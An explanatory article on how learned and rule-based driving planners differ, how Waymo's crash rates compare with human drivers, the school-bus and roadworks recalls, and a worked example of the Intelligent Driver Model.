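# Learned driving policies in unpredictable traffic: where they err, where rules are exact, and which tests show it

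## What a driving policy does, and what makes traffic routine or volatile

In an automated car, a computer does some or all of the driving. Sensors record the surroundings, software works out what is there and where the car should go, and actuators operate the steering and brakes. The driving policy, or planner, is the part of the software that turns the perceived scene into the car's next path and speed. Researchers call the car under study the ego vehicle and every other road user an actor, whether it is a lorry, a cyclist, a pedestrian or a dog.

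Engineers can write a driving policy by hand or fit one to data. In 1989, the experimental system ALVINN followed roads using a small neural network (Kapse, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026). A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples. ALVINN's network took in a coarse camera image and a coarse laser range image, and its output indicated how sharply to turn. Today's networks are much larger and handle junctions, traffic lights and crowds. A learned policy may drive well in ordinary traffic for long stretches and still respond badly when another road user does something unusual.

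### One decision, from sensors to brakes

A car might be travelling at 50 km/h along a city street towards a delivery van stopped at the kerb, with a cyclist about to ride round the van. Kapse divides the work of driving into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Sensing comes first. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar measures the distance and speed of objects even in bad weather. Perception turns these signals into a description of the scene, such as a stationary van, a moving cyclist and the edges of the lane. Prediction, or forecasting, estimates where each actor will be over the next few seconds. In this scene, a good forecast would show the cyclist moving out towards the middle of the road. The planner then chooses between slowing down behind the cyclist and pulling out to pass both the cyclist and the van. Control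 converts the chosen path into a steering angle and a braking force.

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), a planner receives the tracked actors in every cycle, with six-second forecasts of their motion, the areas that vehicles will probably occupy, and a mask of the drivable road. It also receives the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and a navigation command (left, right or straight). It returns six points on the road, spaced half a second apart, which a controller then follows. The car rarely completes a plan, because the next cycle brings a new one. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, the controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023).

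Every part of a driving system after the sensors may be learned. Waymo, which runs a fleet of driverless taxis, describes its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One part of its network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene for the rest of the network. Another part predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those paths.

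Forecasting can also be simple arithmetic. Dauner and colleagues' planner uses forecasts that assume each actor will continue in a straight line at its present speed. A conventional controller usually handles control, though some networks output steering and throttle directly. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a steering command is much harder to constrain than a path, which engineers can check against the road edge and the positions of other actors.

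### Kinds of planner

A rule-based planner decides using formulas, searches and checks that engineers wrote. For example, it brakes when the gap to the car ahead falls below the distance a car-following formula prescribes. To find out why the car braked, someone can look up the line of code that produced the command.

A learned planner gets its decisions from a neural network. For example, a network fitted to thousands of recorded drives moves out early for the cyclist beside the van because human drivers in the recordings did so, although nobody wrote a rule for it. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, none of which has a meaning by itself, so there is no comparable answer to why the car moved out. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual expectation that rule-based planners are predictable but struggle with unfamiliar situations, while learned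 planners adapt better but are hard to interpret or verify. This is a hypothesis that needs testing, because it does not follow from the definitions.

In a hybrid planner, learned and hand-written parts both shape the final path. For example, a network proposes several ways past the van, and a hand-written check rejects any that would come too close to the cyclist. Dauner and colleagues instead start from a rule-based path and let a network shift its more distant points. Aurora's *Future of AI in Self-Driving* describes a system that proposes a broad set of behaviours, ranks them and follows the best one until new sensor data arrive. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) sorts methods by the role that learning plays, with a separate category for classical planners that learning merely augments.

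An end-to-end model is a single trained model that covers more of the pipeline, from sensor data to a planned path. For example, it might take in camera images of the street and plan a path round the van and the cyclist. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, contrast this with systems that treat detection and motion prediction as separate tasks. An end-to-end model may still have recognisable parts inside. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if training couples its parts around the final driving behaviour, even where it keeps explicit objects, maps and forecasts. Look's experiments depend on that inner structure, because they replace only the planner in UniAD, an end-to-end model with separate internal stages for tracking, mapping and forecasting, and leave its perception unchanged.

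Companies use the label "end-to-end" loosely, and they have a commercial interest in which approach prevails. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems and reports Waymo's view that "pure" systems of this kind lack sufficient safeguards. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains its model end to end. Aurora, which sells a competing approach, expects that systems marketed as end-to-end will turn out not to be so in practice. A company's label is therefore weak evidence of how its cars choose a path. It is more useful to ask which parts learn, which parts engineers wrote, and which of them determines the final path.

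### Imitation and trial and error

Two training methods account for most learned planners. One is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded drives. The network receives the scene with the cyclist and outputs a path, and training adjusts the network's numbers to bring that path closer to the human driver's. The measure of closeness can be very simple. For one of their planners, Dauner and colleagues minimize the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and recorded points over eight seconds of driving.

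Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, normally in simulation, against a numerical reward. For example, a simulated car attempts the same motorway merge many thousands of times, gaining points for progress and losing points for collisions, and training makes the manoeuvres that score higher more likely. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes the mathematical setting as a Markov decision process, which represents the world as states, actions and rewards, and in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

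Imitation learning needs recordings of good driving, and those recordings define what good driving is. Reinforcement learning needs no human demonstrations, but engineers have to write the reward and build the simulator. They can also combine the methods, training a policy by imitation first and then refining it by trial and error. Neither method is tied to one architecture. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that "end-to-end" refers to a model's scope, and that imitation, reinforcement learning or a mixture of both can train such a model.

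### Routine and volatile traffic

An ego vehicle following a car that holds a steady 80 km/h on a dry, straight road is in routine traffic. The right action depends almost entirely on the current gap, the two vehicles' current speeds and the speed limit. If the gap is too short, the ego vehicle should ease off.

Suppose a second car is slightly ahead in the next lane, and its driver swerves across the ego vehicle's path to catch an exit. The right action may be to brake hard, brake gently or move over, depending on how far the other car comes across and whether its driver turns back partway. In volatile traffic, the right action depends on what actors do next, and they may do something unusual. Just before the swerve, the positions and speeds might be the same as in routine traffic, so a snapshot of the scene would not distinguish the two cases. This is why forecasting matters much more in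 volatile traffic.

Even steady traffic is not strictly deterministic. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, calls an environment deterministic if its current state and the agent's own action completely determine the next state. The chapter classes taxi driving as "clearly stochastic", because nobody can predict traffic exactly and because tyres burst and engines seize without warning. The definition excludes uncertainty that arises purely from other agents' choices, so chess counts as deterministic even though neither player can foresee the other's move. The uncertainty a swerving driver creates is partly of this kind. The distinction matters little for a planner, which has to allow for several possible moves either way because no sensor shows what another driver intends.

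Routine and volatile traffic thus differ in degree, since even a steady car ahead may brake without warning. Volatility depends on how wide the range of plausible next moves is and how much the right response differs across that range. A car weaving behind a concrete barrier is unpredictable, but it hardly affects what the ego vehicle should do. A pedestrian who stands at the kerb looking at a phone has only two likely moves, but they call for opposite responses. Volatile traffic can also be common, as it is outside a school every weekday afternoon.

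### Approximation error and model error

A planner can be wrong in two different ways. One is approximation error, the gap between the action a policy should output and the action its fitted function does output. If the ego vehicle should leave 1.5 metres when it passes the cyclist and the network's path leaves 1.3, the approximation error is 20 centimetres. A fitted function nearly always has some approximation error, because training adjusts it to a finite set of examples and it has to fill in everything between and beyond them.

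Model error is the gap between real traffic and the simplified description a planner uses in its calculations. The swerving car described earlier travels at 15 metres per second, so a planner that forecasts in straight lines places it 30 metres further along its lane in two seconds. Half a second after this forecast, the car starts to move sideways at 2 metres per second. At the end of the two seconds, it is 3 metres to the side of its forecast position, with most of its body in the ego vehicle's lane. The planner calculated correctly from a false description of the car's motion. A new forecast in the next cycle will pick up the sideways movement, but by then the ego vehicle has less room to react.

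A rule-based planner can calculate exactly and still be wrong. Dauner and colleagues describe the output of the best-known car-following rule as "analytically determined", meaning that the same inputs always give the same acceleration, with no fitting involved. Hand-written searches are less exact, since they examine a grid or a sample of paths and can miss a better one in between. The simplification often happens before the planner runs. Kapse notes that perception usually passes on each object as a labelled box, which drops much of the context. For example, a box labelled "cyclist" doesn't record that the cyclist glanced over their shoulder.

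A learned planner instead approximates behaviour that may be richer than any rule, such as the extra room a careful driver gives a wobbling cyclist. It may also respond to the glance if its inputs include it. However, its output is not guaranteed to follow from a stated principle, and small errors can build up as the car drives.

This division has exceptions. A policy trained by trial and error learns its simulator's simplifications, so it can also suffer from model error. In some of Look's simulated scenes, a car steers at the ego vehicle, and the forecasts that the hand-written planners rely on do not anticipate the turn. A neural network produces those forecasts, so the planners are calculating correctly from a learned component's wrong prediction.

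Approximation error also depends on there being a right answer. In imitation learning, what one human driver did on one occasion stands in for that answer. Guan and colleagues object that such a recording is not universally optimal, because a driver turning across oncoming traffic may reasonably wait, creep forward or go. A planner that waits where the human went differs from the recording but has not necessarily made a mistake.

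### What to compare, and how to test it

Arguments about learned driving often mix up three comparisons that need different evidence. The first compares automated cars with human drivers. It concerns the whole vehicle, including its sensors and software, and the streets where its operator allows it to drive. The second compares learned planners with rule-based ones, and everything except the planner should stay the same, as when Look swaps planners on identical perception. The third compares routine scenes with unusual ones, using the same planner in both.

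Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A fleet's crashing less often than human drivers does not show that learning beats rules, because the cars may use both. A learned planner may score better on average than a rule-based one because it does better in routine scenes, yet do worse in unusual ones. A planner that handles a swerving car badly may still handle it better than most people would.

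The testing method also matters. An open-loop test compares a planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls this the easiest way to test an imitation-learning model. The plan never moves the car, so the next recorded moment is the same however bad the plan was.

In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, in a simulator or on a road, so each action changes the situation it meets next. In a simulator, the other actors may either repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does (log replay) or respond to it (reactive traffic).

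## How automated cars compare with human drivers on public roads

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. In the United States, companies that run automated cars must report crashes, but not mileage, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Researchers who want to include other companies therefore have to compare the crashes themselves rather than crash rates.

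### Comparing crashes with crashes

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, collected records of 35,113 crashes involving human-driven cars and 2,100 involving cars with some automation. In the second group, 1,099 crashes involved cars at Level 4 of the industry's automation scale, which can drive without human supervision under certain conditions. The other 1,001 involved cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over.

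For their main analysis, Abdel-Aty and Ding used a smaller set of 548 Level 4 crashes in California. They matched each one with five human crashes at the same location, controlling for the day of the week and the time of day. Where a location had too few human crashes, they used similar locations within five miles. This matching reduces the risk of mistaking a difference in where and when cars drive for a difference in how they drive. They then fitted a conditional logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how a feature such as rain changes the odds, within each matched set, that a crash involved the automated car.

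The model gives an odds ratio for each feature. A value below 1 means that the feature is rarer in the automated cars' crashes than in the matched human ones, after adjusting for the other features in the model. Most values were below 1; they were 0.34 for rain, 0.46 for rear-end collisions, 0.30 for driving straight ahead and 0.02 for running off the road. The odds ratio for dawn or dusk was 5.25, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation in the sample) of 2.55 to 10.79. For turning it was 1.99 (1.98 in the abstract), with an interval of 1.42 to 2.78.

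A study of crashes alone cannot show how likely a car is to crash, although the abstract presents these figures as chances of having an accident, lower for automated cars in most scenarios and higher at twilight or when turning. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 10 of them while turning, and an automated fleet has 20 crashes over the same distance, 4 of them while turning. The odds that a crash happened during a turn are 4 to 16 for the fleet and 10 to 90 for the humans, an odds ratio of 2.25, even though the fleet had 60% fewer turning crashes per mile. Similarly, an odds ratio far below 1 can occur alongside a higher crash rate in a given scenario if the fleet crashes more often overall.

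Dividing the share of automated cars' crashes that are of one type by the same share for human drivers gives a ratio of shares. This equals the automated-to-human ratio of per-mile rates for that type, divided by the same ratio for all crashes. The ratio of shares can be calculated from crash records alone, but the per-mile rates also require mileage. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge in their methods that the two groups' exposure is too unequal for a direct comparison, and that they are looking for differences in the character of crashes.

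The twilight figure needs particular care because the unmatched records show a difference in the opposite direction, with dawn and dusk accounting for 3.5% of crashes among cars with some automation and 4.9% among human-driven cars. Controlling for time of day also removes much of the variation in light within each matched set, so the estimate is probably based on a small number of crashes, which would help to explain its wide interval. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows and changing light may confuse the sensors, but they cannot test this with their data.

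Combining driver assistance with full automation also makes crash data harder to interpret, because a crash in an assisted car reflects both the software and the person responsible for supervising it. Pedestrians made up 3% of the participants in the combined automated and assisted crashes and 15% in the human ones. Crediting that whole gap to automation would be a mistake, because drivers use assistance mostly on highways, where there are few pedestrians. The matched odds avoid this problem by using only Level 4 cars, but a person may still be driving a Level 4 test car. In 72% of the cases where such a car ran into the back of a human-driven one, the test car was in conventional mode, with a human in control. Abdel-Aty and Ding list the difficulty of telling which system was active in a crash as a limitation of their study.

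A newer preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), makes the same kind of comparison for driverless cars only. It compares reports that companies filed with NHTSA to a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

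This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result on turning, because a turn across another vehicle's path is only one kind of turning crash, and the two studies use different cars and different comparisons. A weakness of Jang's result is that a language model sorted the crash reports into types, and it agreed with NHTSA's structured data in 74% of the cases where a check was possible. Jang calculates that this sorting could have produced the finding by mistake only if the model missed more than half of all turn-across-path crashes.

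Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. Among human drivers, the ratio is one to one. The lower ratio is some evidence of how the cars drive, but abrupt braking would also lower it by causing other vehicles to hit them more often. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how often the cars were stationary at the moment of a rear-end impact.

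### Crashes per mile

IIHS researchers had Waymo's mileage, so they could calculate its crash rate. They started with 736 public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which automation was engaged, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers.

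The IIHS summary gives no confidence intervals. A count of 64 can easily vary by a quarter through chance, so a rough calculation gives a reduction of between 59% and 75%. That range does not account for errors in the human rate or in judging which crashes people would report. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

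Waymo's own comparison covers more driving. The peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used 56.7 million driverless miles and divided crashes into eleven types. Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. The table shows how this difference varies by crash type.

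| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
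| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction. Jang found that in most of these another driver runs into the automated car, which may explain why, since good driving can do less to prevent that. The large reduction at junctions agrees with Jang's low share of turn-across-path crashes, because a crash type whose rate falls by more than the total must become a smaller share of all crashes.

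Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than the human rate predicts, a difference of 55 crashes. That works out to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still, so showing a low death rate takes far more miles.

These percentages depend strongly on the choice of benchmark. Waymo's cars had similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human benchmarks were 6.71 and 1.95, so the reductions were 90% and 71%, respectively. IIHS instead found a much smaller reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the two analyses count different kinds of crashes over different years. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes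 people report to the police.

### Objections to the human benchmark

Human drivers often fail to report crashes, while an automated car's sensors detect even light contact. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing raw crash reports would therefore make automated cars look worse than they are. To address this, Waymo focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, and it raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationwide that are not reported to police. It acknowledges that the true share may vary by city. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 74%, rather than 82%.

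Some studies compare automated cars with human drivers by counting liability insurance claims, so they do not depend on police reports. One analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo carried out such research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

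In the same analysis, the reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. Newer brakes and warning systems evidently explain little of the gap between the automated fleet and a human-driven population that includes old cars.

Adjusting for empty cars is harder. About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had no one on board, so there were fewer people to hurt. In one comparison, Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had someone on board, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Jang measured injuries per crash, so this percentage cannot simply be subtracted from Waymo's reduction in injuries per mile. Airbag deployments are a more reliable measure because they depend much less on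 how many people were in the car. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

Some critics think the average driver is the wrong standard for automated cars. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA objects that this sets the bar far too low. IIHS's president gave such lapses as a reason for the cars' advantage. The objection does not make the crash rates wrong. Deciding whether robotaxis would make a city's streets safer requires comparing them with the drivers who are actually there, but judging whether the software drives as well as it should requires comparing it with a better driver.

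The results also apply only to some roads. Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways for both its cars and human drivers, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison fairer for those streets, but it does not measure safety elsewhere. No comparable rate exists for companies that keep their mileage private. Cruise, a rival operator, accounted for 50 of the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but nobody outside the company could tell whether that was high or low for the distance its cars drove.

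### A modelled driver and the Santa Monica collision

Researchers can also compare an automated car with a careful human driver, rather than an average one, by simulating that driver in a reconstruction of a real event. The simulation, called a reference-driver model, specifies the driver's approach speed, when they notice the hazard, their reaction time and how hard they brake. It then calculates whether the vehicle would have hit anything and, if so, at what speed.

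Waymo used such a model after a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in a queue of five near her school and hurried across the road between that car and the large sport utility vehicle ahead of it. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

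Waymo said its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. It also said that, according to a model it called peer-reviewed, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the statement. Both the measured and the modelled speed come from the company. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed and makes no comparison with a human driver.

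If both drivers approach at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. For both vehicles to reach the same point of contact, the human must have started braking 2.3 metres later. At 17 mph, that is a delay of 0.3 seconds, so a small difference in reaction time is enough to produce the gap between 6 and 14 mph. Waymo's claim is therefore plausible, since software can react faster than a person, but a modest change to the model's assumed reaction time would alter the result considerably.

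The approach speed matters even more. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" seems to mean that the modelled human was also driving at 17 mph. Under the assumptions above, a human who reacted just as slowly but had been driving at 10 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. The speed limit there was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. In the notice that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA therefore asks whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. A model that begins when the child appears can show that the car braked well, but not whether it should have been going more slowly among parked cars and children.

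### Stopped school buses

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped until the bus withdraws both signals. This situation is uncommon on most journeys, but it is closer to routine than to volatile traffic because the signals are in plain view. Waymo's cars still repeatedly failed to follow the school bus rule.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the stop arm, while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered other such incidents very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

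Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses in Austin. The school district there documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about the district's letter. She asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to stop operating at those times, Wilkins reports in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

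NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the recall it filed on 10 December, which covers 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off again too early. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as obstructing the bus and moved it on. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behaviour and of no collisions.

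Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November, before the recall filing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the changes made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another violation, which bus cameras recorded on 19 December while an adult and a child were crossing. Waymo said performance had improved materially and it was collecting data on bus light patterns with the district.

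The original explanation is also open to doubt. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations "since May 2025", but Waymo's recall report traces the fault to software that the company did not deploy broadly until mid-September. If some of the nine occurred before then, the change in prediction cannot have caused them.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, and an empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and a vehicle behind it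 followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, but none crashed.

On this occasion the car initially behaved correctly, and better than most of the traffic around it. A human made the immediate error. However, the software had been uncertain enough about a bus with flashing red lights to send a query, and nothing in the car prevented it from acting on a wrong answer. A later change to the prediction software might not have helped.

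The NTSB opened an investigation into the Austin incidents on 23 January, when the district had counted 23 of them. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin bus on 25 March. Phil Koopman, a researcher in automated-vehicle safety, concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

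In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency did so because most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it.

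There is no reliable rate for these incidents. Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses each week, so a few dozen known violations may be a small fraction of those encounters. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as the January video shows, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall. The published documents do not compare the two rates, but they show that a fleet with a very good crash record can keep breaking a simple and important rule. None of these violations caused a collision, so crash rates do not include them.

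### Roadworks, emergency scenes and a power cut

Waymo's cars have also failed in freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of them drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed in late June. Its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so even a collision in one of these zones would not have counted.

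This account resembles the one for the school buses. In both cases, Waymo describes software that put a generally sensible aim ahead of a more important instruction. The aim was to avoid blocking a bus in one case and to steer clear of hazards in the other.

Emergency scenes can create the same conflict, because police officers and fire crews suspend the ordinary traffic rules. Wilkins mentions a Waymo car that drove its passengers through an armed police standoff. The construction-zone update also changed how the cars respond to emergency vehicles. One reported incident is weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

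In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the outage caused a surge of requests. This caution might have caused little trouble at one broken signal, but with hundreds out at once, the cars were all depending on the same limited staff.

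### Which part of the system was at fault

All these records measure the combined performance of the vehicle, its maps, its rules and its remote staff, so a violation seldom shows whether a learned driving policy caused it.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has suggested that end-to-end learning contributes to the school-bus failures. Her suggestion is reasonable because when engineers train a large system as a whole, a change that improves most driving can alter behaviour in some uncommon scene, and there may be no single line of code to correct. Waymo's recall report describes a change in prediction that unintentionally affected cars waiting for buses, and the violations continued after the first repair.

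Waymo's account also supports a different explanation. The change in prediction did harm because it triggered a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, and the company fixed this by stopping that feature from taking precedence over remaining stationary. The recall report does not identify which parts were learned, but if engineers wrote that order of precedence by hand, the failure came from a rule acting on a prediction, and an entirely rule-based planner could have failed in the same way given the same prediction. The January incident also involved a mistaken answer from a person, which no training method for the driving policy would have corrected.

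To decide between these explanations, investigators would need the car's internal records of what it detected, what it predicted the bus would do, which paths it evaluated and why it selected one. They could then replay the scene, changing one component at a time. The NTSB's final reports may supply some of this information.

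## How a hand-written planner works, and where it is precise

An investigator who has the logged inputs can recalculate a rule-based planner's decision on paper. They need only a pocket calculator for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the best-known car-following rule. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing developed it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Engineers have since used it to move the simulated cars around an ego vehicle and to drive the ego vehicle itself.

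### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is shrinking:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v0)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here s* is the desired gap, which changes with speed:

s* = s0 + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | the car's speed | 10 m/s |
| v0 | target speed | 15 m/s |
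| s | gap to the vehicle ahead | 30 m |
| Δv | closing speed | 10 m/s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
| T | time gap to keep | 1.5 s |
| s0 | gap to keep at a standstill | 2 m |
| δ | exponent | 4 |

The 1 in the square brackets stands for full acceleration. The speed term, (v/v0)^δ, cancels more of it as the car approaches its target speed. The gap term, (s*/s)², produces braking when the actual gap is too short. The desired gap, s*, is the sum of the space to keep at a standstill, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and a margin for closing in on a slower vehicle.

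In the example, the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary car 30 metres ahead. The desired gap is 2 + 15 + 35.4, or about 52 metres. The speed term is 0.20 and the gap term is 3.05, so the acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 3.05, or about −2.2 m/s². This is harder braking than the constant 1.7 m/s² that would stop the ego vehicle right at the other car's bumper.

A neural network with fixed weights also usually gives the same answer to the same inputs, but the formula differs in that every number in it has a meaning. If the car ahead were also moving at 10 m/s, the closing margin would be zero, the desired gap would shrink to 17 metres and the ego vehicle would speed up gently, at about 0.5 m/s². The braking in the example therefore comes from the closing speed. An engineer who wants the car to brake harder at this distance can raise T from 1.5 to 2 seconds and calculate in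 advance that braking will rise from 2.2 to 2.9 m/s².

Treiber and colleagues also worked out how the formula behaves throughout the approach to a stationary obstacle. At any moment, the car needs a constant deceleration of at least v²/(2s) to stop in time. If the standstill distance and the time gap are left out, IDM's braking rate is the square of this required deceleration, divided by b. With b at 2 m/s², a car that needs to brake at 1.7 m/s² brakes at only 1.4, while one that needs 2.5 brakes at 3.1. The car therefore brakes less than required when the required deceleration is below b and more when it is above b, and in both cases its braking rate moves towards b. This is why they describe the model as collision-free.

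The guarantee holds only if the stationary car enters the calculation early enough. If it first appears 5 metres ahead, stopping requires braking at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. The formula will output that much braking or more, because b is a preferred deceleration and sets no upper limit.

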